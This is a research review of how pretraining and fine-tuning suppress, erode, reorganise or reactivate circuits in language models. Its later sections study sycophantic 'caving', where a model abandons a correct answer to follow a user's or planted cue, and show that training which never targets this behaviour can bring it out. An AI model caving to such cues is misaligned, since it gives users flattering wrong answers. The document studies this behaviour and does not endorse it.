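The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because both start at 12%. The slower of the two suppressed models reached 44% in 30 steps, while the model that had never seen twists took 300. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories. But the loss on stories with twists shows the same pattern. For the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

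Some circuits did not survive fine-tuning. Light retraining restored the compiled counting model's original ability after Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 0.01, but not after they did so at 0.1. On another compiled task, finding the fifth-largest letter in a string, fine-tuning damaged the sorting step unless the learning rate was very low. Their result therefore holds for gentle fine-tuning, and does not show how long a suppressed circuit lasts.

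### How long does a suppressed circuit last?

After pretraining a model on their artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the rules. The share of omitted rules in the model's output soon fell from one half to almost zero. But when an omitted rule appeared in the input, the model still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

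Suppression comes from a consistent gradient, which pushes the weights in the same direction at every step. With the Adam optimizer, each step has a size of about the learning rate η, so t steps move the weights by about ηt. Erosion comes from random variation between batches of training data. Once the model has stopped using the deleted rules, the gradient on average neither protects nor damages its representation of them, so only this variation remains, and it moves the weights by about η√t. The number of steps needed to move the weights a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for erosion. For example, cutting the learning rate to a third makes suppression take three times as long and erosion nine times as long.

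Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. To test whether continued suppression was causing the erosion, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped penalising tokens that were already improbable. The representations faded as before. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can speed up the fading. It acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, or 100,000 steps for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the fading and could preserve the representations throughout training.

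Unused circuits may deteriorate much sooner in models of natural language. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate at around step 100. The model recovered French almost immediately if they added French text back before this deterioration began, but much more slowly if they added it later. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they found a similar delay between the two changes only in some cases.

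Their work also exposes a weakness of reverse fine-tuning as a test. In the grammar model, relearning began to take longer while a probe could still identify the deleted rules almost perfectly, because continued fine-tuning had made those rules ever less probable and retraining had to undo that first. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is gone. (The relearning test used a single training run.)

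A recovered behaviour also does not show that training removed whatever was suppressing it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights researchers had edited to build in a steering direction. Further fine-tuning could bring back much of the original behaviour, but it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but this change was almost at right angles to the one that would have undone the edit. In terms of the toy example, the behaviour came back while the gate stayed nearly where the edit had put it.

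Suppression has different effects when it starts before the circuit is complete. *DETER* (2026) compared ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a model, then fine-tuned the resulting models on medical papers. Models with suppression during pretraining needed substantially more fine-tuning to catch up with an unrestricted model than models pretrained on data with the medical text filtered out. They also needed more than models treated after pretraining with RMU, an unlearning method. If they had contained a finished circuit under a wrapper, they would have needed less fine-tuning than the filtered models. So a model exposed to a topic in pretraining does not necessarily contain a dormant circuit for it. This matters for any claim that developers have merely suppressed an ability, such as the ability to report internal states.

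### Circuits move during pretraining

Circuits can also fall out of use during pretraining. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After "A B … A", they attend to B and raise its probability. Xu used sequences of random tokens to test every attention head in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, at a series of checkpoints. A head passed if it attended to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.

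Of the heads in either the first set to pass the test or the final set, 33% were in both sets in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 29% in OLMoE. Each final set had only a few heads, so one head can change these percentages a lot. In OLMo 1B, new heads joined and none dropped out. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern entirely, including one OLMoE head that fell from 156 times the baseline to 1.

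In Pythia, the heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token. Ablating them early in training lowered accuracy on the induction task by 10.2 percentage points, but ablating them at the end had no detectable effect. The OLMoE head that fell to 1 instead became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the previous occurrence of the current token. Finding that occurrence is one of the steps of induction, and ablating the head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from a final accuracy of only 4–5%. Its role in the circuit had changed, so a test based on its old attention pattern would wrongly count it as unused.

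Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found similar changes in the circuit for subject-verb agreement, which makes "are" more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They studied Pythia-1b and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. Pythia-1b was right on 99% of their test pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000, and it ended at 95%. They also counted the neurons at the subject noun needed to account for at least half of the effect, in tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and ended at 31. So a circuit can consolidate, in the sense of becoming more compact, without any post-training.

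The attention heads involved also changed. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's grammatical number to the position of the verb. From step 18,000, a head in layer 13 was the most important, and many of the neurons that had fed the leading layer-15 head now fed this one. In six of the ten smaller runs, the most important head at the end also differed from the one at step 2,000. Components can therefore become connected in new ways while the model's behaviour barely changes.

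In earlier work on Pythia, the general method a circuit used stayed consistent across training while the neurons involved fluctuated. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue from this in *Position* that researchers should describe circuits at a level that remains stable, though in some settings even the general method varies. If a circuit uses different attention heads after fine-tuning, that alone does not show that fine-tuning created it rather than activating a dormant circuit. Researchers also need to know how much the circuit would have changed over the same number of steps of ordinary pretraining.

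### Dormant or gone?

A head that drops out of a circuit might keep its old mechanism in the weights, or later training might have overwritten it. Ablation cannot distinguish these cases, because it removes what the head does now without testing what it could do. Pythia's former induction heads look like the dormant heads that Guo and colleagues described, which could become active again on a different kind of text. Xu tested the former induction heads only on random sequences, so they might still work on some natural text.

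A more direct test would force a former induction head to attend to the token it would once have copied. If its output-value circuit still raises that token's probability, only the part that directs attention has changed, and the circuit is dormant. If not, training has overwritten the copying part too. Another test would briefly retrain the model on text full of repeated patterns and check whether induction appears sooner in former induction heads than in heads that never performed it.

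Existing evidence gives little sign that models keep disused components as backups. The number of attention sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia and from 11 to 202 in OLMo, and Xu found no head that stopped being a sink. In Pythia-1b, disabling the layer-13 agreement head at the end of training still removed about two thirds of the model's preference for the correct verb. The previous leading head, two layers later, could have compensated, but it evidently did not make up for most of the loss.

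In two of the Pythia-410m runs that Yao and colleagues studied, training suffered sudden setbacks after the agreement circuit had shrunk. In one run, none of the 12 neurons from the previous checkpoint examined were in the later set of 30. In the other, only 1 of 35 remained in a new set of 255. Neither run simply returned to the circuit it had just been using, though the setbacks may have damaged those circuits, and the new sets may include neurons from the much larger early circuits.

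Leftover structure can also be useless or harmful. Biderman and colleagues point to neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object, which were once seen as natural units of the network's knowledge. Researchers later found that these neurons hurt performance and were remnants of early training, so switching them back on would not recover a lost skill.

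## Does a fine-tuned model use the old circuit or a new one?

Whether a fine-tuned model keeps using the old circuit seems to depend on how well the base model already does the task. When the base model does fairly well, fine-tuning mostly strengthens its existing circuit. When the base model mostly fails, many of the same components stay involved, but the important connections between them change. This could mean that fine-tuning created a new circuit or strengthened an old one.

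### Tracking boxes after arithmetic training

Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on the same synthetic arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all the weights.

In the box task, the list names each object before its box ("The apple is in Box F"), while the question names the box first ("Box F contains the"), so the model cannot answer just by finding a matching phrase and copying the next word. A random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

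To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they used path patching, which tests one connection at a time. They ran the model on a normal prompt, but replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a prompt with random boxes and objects, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that feed them. This gave 90 heads, and they dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

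The last group has 40 heads, called value fetchers, which copy the object. To show that two earlier groups supply the object's position, Prakash and colleagues took those groups' activations from a second prompt, whose answer was at a different place in the list, and copied them into the model's run on the first prompt. The model then tended to name the object at that place in the first prompt's list. The two earlier groups therefore carry a position, not the name of the object or the letter of the box.

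They then ran the same 72 heads on their own in all four models. The table also shows the result for a larger circuit they later found in Goat.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads only | Goat's 175 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 79% |

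In the two arithmetic models, the old heads alone reach 88–89% of the whole model's accuracy. They also do better than they did in Llama-7B, so training improved either these heads or the MLPs, which stayed active throughout. But this improvement accounts for only six or seven points of the 16-point gain, and the rest depends on other heads.

A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads each, including 54 of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components that do the same jobs as the old ones. Some of this growth may come from how they ran the search. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, and before pruning they kept 90 heads in Llama-7B but 200 in each fine-tuned model. For the group that reads the structure of the list, they kept 5 candidates in Llama-7B and 40 in Goat, so the final counts of 5 and 39 are hardly comparable.

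Many of the extra heads also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning. The 175 heads in Goat's circuit score 77% in the unmodified Llama-7B, 11 points more than the whole model. Some of Llama-7B's other heads must therefore interfere with the task, as Prakash and colleagues suspect, and the base model contains a better box-tracking circuit than its accuracy suggests. This is weak evidence that the circuit was under-used, because FLoat's circuit, with the same number of heads, scores only 69% in Llama-7B, and the search that picked the heads used a fine-tuned model. Otherwise, the study shows fine-tuning strengthening a circuit that already worked.

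To find out which step had improved, they developed cross-model activation patching. They ran both models on the same prompt and copied the output of a group of heads from the tuned model into the base model. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the tuned models. But the value fetchers come last, so their output reflects any improvements in earlier steps as well as their own.

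Copying the output of the position transmitters, an earlier group, also raised accuracy substantially. This result is more informative because Llama-7B's own value fetchers still had to turn the position into an answer. They could therefore already use a better position signal than the base model gave them.

Fine-tuning may also have given the models more ways to do the task when part of the circuit is disabled. Disabling all 40 value fetchers reduces Llama-7B's accuracy to 19%, close to guessing. Disabling all 68 in Goat's circuit reduces its accuracy to 41%, and the same test reduces FLoat's to 51%.

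### Strengthening and corrupting a circuit in GPT-2

The arithmetic data contained no boxes, whereas Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 Small directly on the task they were studying. This was the name-completion task mentioned earlier, in which the right name is the one that appears only once. In the known circuit for this task, name-mover heads copy the right name to the output, and negative name movers make that name less likely. S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the name that appears twice.

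They trained the model on 6,360 sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and measured the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The margin rose from 3.55 in the original model to 6.3 after one epoch, 11.6 after three and 26.8 after 100.

The circuit also grew, from 1.92% of the model after one epoch to 2.68% after 100, as new heads took on the same roles as old ones. But nearly all of the improvement came from the original circuit's heads. After three epochs, those heads alone came within 2.2 of the larger circuit's margin of 11.5. After 100 epochs, they came within 0.4 of its margin of 26.7. The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they work against the right answer.

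In one case, fine-tuning came close to activating a dormant component. After three epochs, head 10 of layer 10, a backup name mover, behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct effect on the output had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Training can therefore recruit a spare head even while the main circuit works. However, the head already had a small effect before fine-tuning, and using it gave the model no new ability.

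Training on other data had smaller effects. The margin was 5.4 in a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions and 4.5 in one trained on mathematics. It was 3.5 in one trained on Wikipedia text, about the same as in the original GPT-2.

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on wrong answers. When the target was the repeated name, the margin fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it. When the target was a random name, the name movers could no longer copy the correct name, because the S-inhibition heads now steered them away from both names in the sentence. In both cases, most of the changes were in the original circuit. A list of components would look much the same before and after training, even though the circuit's function had reversed in the first case.

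The original roles returned after a few epochs of retraining on correct sentences, and the circuit became stronger than in the original GPT-2. The old mechanism may have survived the corruption, as in the wrapper experiments. But the same training also strengthens these heads in an undamaged model, and the experiment did not include a model that had never had the circuit. The corrupting training was also short and used a low learning rate, so it may have left most of the old weights nearly intact. The same pattern of strengthening, corruption and recovery appeared in GPT-2's circuit for completing a year with a later one.

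### Tasks the base model mostly fails

Both studies used tasks that the base model could already do. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* argues that this choice makes fine-tuning more likely to only seem to enhance old mechanisms, and uses harder arithmetic tasks instead. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B correctly answered 47% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 100, 10% of those with numbers up to 500, and 16% of questions about number sequences. Training all the weights raised these scores to 97%, 64% and 92%.

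Testing every connection by patching would take too long here, so the study uses EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) to estimate the effects. An edge is a connection between two components, and its score is approximately

|(a′ − a) · ḡ|,

where a is the activation that the edge carries on the normal prompt and a′ is the activation on an altered prompt with a different answer. ḡ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, averaged over five points between the two. A high score means that the edge carries different information on the two prompts and that the output is sensitive to the difference. The 5% of edges with the highest scores form the circuit.

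During fine-tuning, most of the components (nodes) stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them (edges) changed two to three times as much as the nodes did, relative to the number of each at the start. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Training all the weights gave the same pattern, and edges also changed more than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

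Part of the gap between edges and nodes comes from how they are counted. A node normally belongs to a circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a node has three edges and each has an independent 20% chance of dropping out, the node loses all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). So even random changes to the edges would leave most of the nodes in place.

The rate also averages the changes between consecutive checkpoints, rather than comparing the first circuit with the last. An edge near the cutoff that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though it is back in the circuit.

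Even so, the changes appear where training needs more capacity. The researchers gave LoRA a higher rank, which allows a wider range of changes, in the five layers with the most changed edges. This gave 92% accuracy on number sequences, compared with 82% when they raised the rank in five random layers instead. The difference was only about one to two points on some other tasks.

### Is a changed connection a new one?

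All components of a transformer read from and write to the same residual stream, so training doesn't add or remove separate connections between them. An edge is strong if one component writes along directions that a later one reads and the output depends on the result. An edge can therefore enter the top 5% for different reasons.

Suppose an edge between two components carries a signal of 0.4, and each unit of signal changes the output by 2, for a score of 0.8. If the cutoff is 1, the edge is not in the circuit. Training could strengthen a later layer so that each unit changes the output by 3. The score becomes 1.2 and the edge joins the circuit, even though neither component has changed. An old connection has gained influence. But if the signal starts at 0 because the second component does not use the first one's output, training has to align the two, which creates a new composition. Counting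 the edges above the cutoff cannot distinguish these cases.

Results from IA3, one of the training methods in the arithmetic study, suggest that the first case is common. IA3 learns only multipliers for activations the model already computes, which is close to adjusting a large set of gates. It changed fewer nodes and edges than LoRA did, but edges changed more than nodes, and the study still counts the outcome as a new circuit.

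The study's two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, are a better candidate for new composition. Pythia-1.4B solved 0.9% of them before fine-tuning and about 60–67% afterwards, depending on the method. Before fine-tuning, it could already do 47% of small additions and subtractions and 40% of multiplications and divisions. If it could have chained the two at those rates, it would have solved roughly 19% of the two-step problems, so it may have lacked the link between the steps.

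The circuits give modest evidence that the model reused parts of the single-step circuits for the two-step task. Of the 100 strongest edges for the two-step task, 69 are also among the 100 strongest in the combined circuits for the single steps. The evidence is only modest because the circuits for the two single steps share 51 of their top 100 edges with each other, and circuits for quite different tasks often overlap heavily.

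A more direct test would be to examine the tuned circuit's edges in the base model. If they already ranked just below the cutoff and ablating them in the base model had some effect, training probably strengthened existing connections. If they had no effect in the base model even when an experimenter supplied a strong signal, training probably created them. Cross-model patching could supply that signal, but the arithmetic study does not use it.

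Important edges can also shift on tasks with well-known circuits. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four such tasks, including the task with names, until it answered every question correctly. The circuits found in the original weights matched the tuned model's circuits less closely than those found by a method designed to predict how training would change them.

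### Converting a model to write in a different order

After a larger change in training, a model can use much less of the old circuit. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes from left to right and each token can draw only on earlier ones. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks, fills them in over several steps, and can use the text on both sides of a blank. Developers can convert an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by training it further, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch.

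*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two masked diffusion models, Dream-Base-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, with the autoregressive models they were trained from, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B respectively. Two of the four tasks, choosing the right name and completing a year with a later one, depend mostly on earlier text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and in semantic infilling it must supply a missing phrase between two passages.

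For each model and task, the table shows roughly how many of the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores the original and converted models have in common, calculated from the published overlaps. It also shows the average layer of the important components, weighted by their scores, before and after conversion.

| Task | Qwen to Dream: shared edges | Average layer | Llama to DiffuLLaMA: shared edges | Average layer |
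|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On the names task, the shared edges still matter. Ablating them reduced accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92%. On Countdown, Dream uses almost none of Qwen's top edges, and the important components are much earlier in the network. Ablating these early components hurt accuracy more than ablating random or late ones.

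Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old pathways where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the task needs the whole sequence. The shift to earlier layers supports this in both pairs of models, but the overlap in edges supports it less consistently. Dream shares more edges with Qwen on infilling than on names, although infilling should need more reorganisation.

Some of the new computation cannot have been dormant. Tokens in the original model could not attend to later ones, so no route could carry information from later text back to an earlier blank. The individual heads might still do much the same work while attending to a wider range of tokens, and low overlap among the top edges does not rule that out. The top 1,000 edges are also a summary of the computation rather than a complete circuit.

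The comparison also leaves out the problems that only Dream can solve, which would be the best place to look for a new mechanism. Accuracy on Countdown rose from 24% in Qwen to 48% in Dream, but Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both models solved. Because conversion changes the training objective, the data and the way the model produces text all at once, the results do not show which of these caused the reorganisation.

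### Making a circuit smaller on purpose

In the box-tracking and GPT-2 studies, the circuit seemed to grow with fine-tuning. By contrast, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained models to consolidate their circuits into fewer connections.

In each round, the method ranks the edges by EAP-IG score and cuts the weakest 30%, replacing their activations with those from an altered prompt. It then trains a LoRA update until the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities. If task accuracy falls by more than five points, or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

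Senthil Kumar applied this method to four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the best circuit that a published search method found in the unmodified model. On average it was about eight times smaller. The same pruning procedure without weight updates gave circuits about seven times larger than the condensed ones, so the reduction came mostly from training, not from a better search.

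For GPT-2's names task, condensation left a circuit of 24 heads, 17 of which have a known role in the published circuit. An equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model required 61 heads, 36 of which have no known role. The condensed circuit kept all three main name movers but dropped three of the eight backup name movers.

Senthil Kumar also looked up the condensed edges in the original model, much as the test for changed connections requires. In the median case, the original model's circuit contained all of the condensed edges, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. The top 13% of the original ranking was enough to include every condensed edge. Training therefore concentrated the behaviour in connections that already mattered, though the computation inside each component may have changed. None of this involved a dormant circuit, because the models could already do nearly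 all of these tasks.

Ordinary fine-tuning only partly concentrates the circuits. After standard SFT on a task, the same search found circuits about half the size of those in the unmodified models, but still nearly five times larger than the condensed ones. The models also became 37% worse at predicting other text by the same measure. Training the models to match their original outputs without cutting any edges did not concentrate the circuits at all. The strong compression therefore depends on deliberate pruning, and we should not expect it from ordinary post-training, which has no pruning step.

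The two studies measure circuit size differently, which may explain why SFT halves the circuit here while fine-tuning enlarged it in GPT-2. Senthil Kumar counts the edges needed to keep accuracy within five points of the whole model's, while Chhabra and colleagues include every head they find contributing to the task. When training raises the margin from 3.55 to 26.8, many more heads can contribute, yet a small part of the circuit may be enough to get the answer right. A change in size is therefore not good evidence of whether fine-tuning created a new circuit or kept the original one.

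The evidence for other training methods is less clear. DPO concentrated the circuits more than SFT did, but it badly damaged the models' general ability to predict text. One form of RL also concentrated the circuits, while another spread them out and accuracy fell from 76% to 49%. Senthil Kumar considers these results inconclusive because the sampled answers were nearly always wrong or nearly always right, which gave the models little to learn from during RL.

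## Can training that never targets a behaviour switch on its circuit?

Training can bring out a behaviour that never appears in the training data. The best-studied case is a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, which Gupta and colleagues call caving. They followed the attention heads behind it from base models through successive stages of post-training. Their study comes closer than any other to testing all four claims of the hypothesis.

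They used multiple-choice questions with four types of cue, each pointing to a wrong option without real evidence: a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example that answers the same question wrongly. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it. Every post-trained model they tested caved to all four types, at rates from 4% to 98%.

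### Eight heads behind four kinds of cue

Gupta and colleagues looked for the heads responsible using questions where a cue had made the model switch its answer. They replaced one head's output at the end of the prompt with its output at the end of the same prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers this reversed, then replaced the outputs of the top eight together. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers in the post-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%, so the mechanism there is more spread out.

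Gupta and colleagues tested whether the four types of cue had separate mechanisms, which could have made the top eight heads a mixture of them. They chose heads using three types of cue and tested them on the fourth. These heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switched answers in the two models they tested.

However, random heads are a weak comparison, because circuits for unrelated tasks often share components. Some of the eight heads may help to choose any answer, with or without a cue. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separated the two roles in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding a second kind of prompt, which contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. Heads that retrieve answers should matter for both kinds of prompt, while heads that carry the user's opinion should matter only when the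 prompt contains one.

They found both kinds. Answer retrieval begins at layer 17, but the opinion influences the result from around layer 12, through a small set of heads. On questions where the model had caved, restoring the outputs of four of these heads to their values without the opinion reduced caving from 100% to 13.5%. The main head in Gupta and colleagues' Llama circuit is in layer 17, so it may well be part of the general machinery for answering.

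### The heads before post-training

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their base-model weights should reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into the Tulu-3 SFT model. Caving barely changed, going from 80% to 81–82%. In this and the next two experiments, caving means the share of all cued prompts answered with the cued option, on a fixed set of questions. To check that copying weights can affect caving at all, they copied the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the base model, which raised the base model's caving in chat format from 21% to 90%.

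So post-training did not need to change those weights. But the copied heads still received inputs from the tuned model's other layers, and training may have changed those layers' outputs.

Chen and colleagues compared the heads' effects in the Llama-3.1-8B base and instruct models. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. The instruct model's top ten opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model, on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. The retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both models. Picking the heads that are strongest after training exaggerates the increase, but a line fitted to all the early heads still had a slope of 1.33, against 1.01 for the late heads. These results support the view that the circuit was already present in the base model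 and that post-training consolidated it. They also suggest that post-training strengthened the part that carries the opinion more than the part that produces an answer.

### Dormant only in chat format

The evidence for under-use is more complicated. Developers usually test post-trained models in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Most base models do poorly in this format. On these questions, four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues studied gave the right answer only 11% to 16% of the time, even without a cue. That leaves few correct answers for a cue to change, so these models seem almost immune to cues.

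Plain text makes the comparison fairer because both base and post-trained models can read it. The table shows how often each model followed the cue on questions that both versions answered correctly without it.

| Model | Plain text: base → post-trained | Chat format: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% → 62% | 0% → 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% |
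| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% → 8% | 20% → 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% |

In chat format, post-training appears to make four of the models cave much more. In plain text, it makes five of the six cave less, although the drop in Gemma-2-2B is small enough to be chance. The increase in OLMo-2 is also uncertain, because it was no longer significant when Gupta and colleagues scored the model's generated text instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

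The circuit is therefore not dormant in general. Base models readily follow cues in plain text, and the behaviour largely disappears only in chat format. Most of these models also rarely answer multiple-choice questions correctly in that format, so the deficit there extends beyond cue-following.

### Two hundred examples without cues

Gupta and colleagues then tested how much training it takes to bring out caving in chat format. They used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In three runs with different examples, caving rose to between 86% and 94%, compared with 80% for the SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples.

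Training on 200 examples of coding help also raised caving to between 81% and 91%. This makes it less likely that the models caved because assistant examples, even without cues, had taught them to be agreeable. The same eight heads were involved in the new behaviour. Patching them reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers after general training and 37% to 58% after training on code, compared with at most 4% for random heads.

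This is good evidence that training on the 200 general examples switched on cue-following, but not that it acted on cue-following specifically, since accuracy without cues also rose from 3% to around 50%. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to answer questions in chat format, which allowed its existing tendency to follow cues to appear.

Context can do part of the same job without any training. Eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69%. These questions were ones on which a post-trained model caves, which makes a large effect more likely. On questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the increase in the cued option's probability caused by the cue, which Gupta and colleagues call susceptibility, was smaller:

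| Llama-3.1-8B | Susceptibility (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 31 |
| Base, chat format | 6 |
| Base, chat format after eight dialogue turns | 14 |
| Base, chat format after the same text without speaker roles | 4 |
| SFT model, chat format | 47 |

The chat roles affected whether the base model caved. On 41 questions that it answered correctly after either version of the text, it caved on 46% with the roles and on none without them. These questions are variants of only 11 originals, and the comparison was not planned in advance. The result also doesn't show that role markers alone are enough to make the model cave, because dialogue turns containing false statements left it unable to answer most questions.

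The earlier steering experiment, in which adding one direction raised the base model's caving to 87%, has a similar limit. A direction computed from dialogue in the prompt, without the SFT model, raised caving to 62%, so the effect does not depend entirely on information from the tuned model. But a direction computed from SFT's effect on general prompts produced only 28% caving, even though it was similar to the successful SFT vector (a cosine of about 0.7). The remaining difference evidently matters, and there may be no single chat direction that opens the gate.

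### What reinforcement learning strengthens

The Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 pipelines both end with RL, which follows DPO. Gupta and colleagues compared each model before and after the RL stage. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where RL had changed the weights about one forty-fifth as much as in the 8B model.

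The result varies with the training recipe. Meta's instruct model starts from the same base as Tulu-3-8B, but its susceptibility is 15 to 16 points lower than the final Tulu model's.

To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues ran each model with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the cued option. They measured how much of the difference in susceptibility, S, this transferred:

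M = (S after the swap − S before) / (S of the other model − S before).

An M of 1 means the swap transfers the whole difference. For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both directions and both pipelines. In a related test on such cues, the difference was only about six points, so an M of 0.7 would correspond to roughly four points.

The first controls weakened this result. In Tulu-3, random sets of layers transferred just as much if they included layer 17, which contains the circuit's main head. Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets in each pipeline that avoided the circuit's layers, and each transferred less than 30%. However, these tests used the same questions on which they had noticed layer 17's role, so that part of the explanation still needs an independent test.

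Swapping only the three layers with the heads that attend to the cued option transferred about half of the difference in susceptibility in OLMo-2, but moved susceptibility the wrong way in Tulu-3. RL therefore seems to have strengthened cue-following largely by changing earlier steps. In Tulu-3 these steps occur in layers 10 to 15, roughly where Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion enters the computation in Meta's version of the model. The base model already contains something like this mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues increased these layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal strength, the Llama base model's susceptibility in plain text rose from 5 to 23 points.

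### Other questions and other kinds of pressure

The circuit matters much less when the model writes an answer than when it chooses a letter. Patching it reversed 16% of switched free-form answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching the best random set reversed 5%.

Chen and colleagues found more overlap. When they repeated their search for opinion heads on free-form trivia questions, eight of the top ten were the same as in multiple choice. Both results could hold if the early heads that carry an opinion work across formats and many of Gupta and colleagues' later heads are specific to choosing answer letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, just four of the top ten were the same, and some of the other six seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

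Gupta and colleagues' results did not meet thirteen of the criteria they had set in advance. Nine of these concern the RL stage, including the first set of controls for the attention swap. This weakens the evidence that the circuit is present and that training switches it on less, though the weight-copying tests had no numerical criterion. The account of what RL changed is based on one pair of models in each pipeline.

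### Thinking in the non-thinking mode

RL can also bring out a behaviour that developers have deliberately turned off. Hybrid reasoning models, such as Qwen3, use the same weights in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and in non-thinking mode, it is meant to answer directly. Qwen3's non-thinking prompt contains an empty block where the reasoning would have gone.

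The thinking and non-thinking modes of hybrid models are not fully separate from the start. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 24% on a mathematics competition in non-thinking mode and 63% in thinking mode, but still used about 4,000 tokens per answer in non-thinking mode. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the non-thinking mode of hybrid models as a softened form of thinking.

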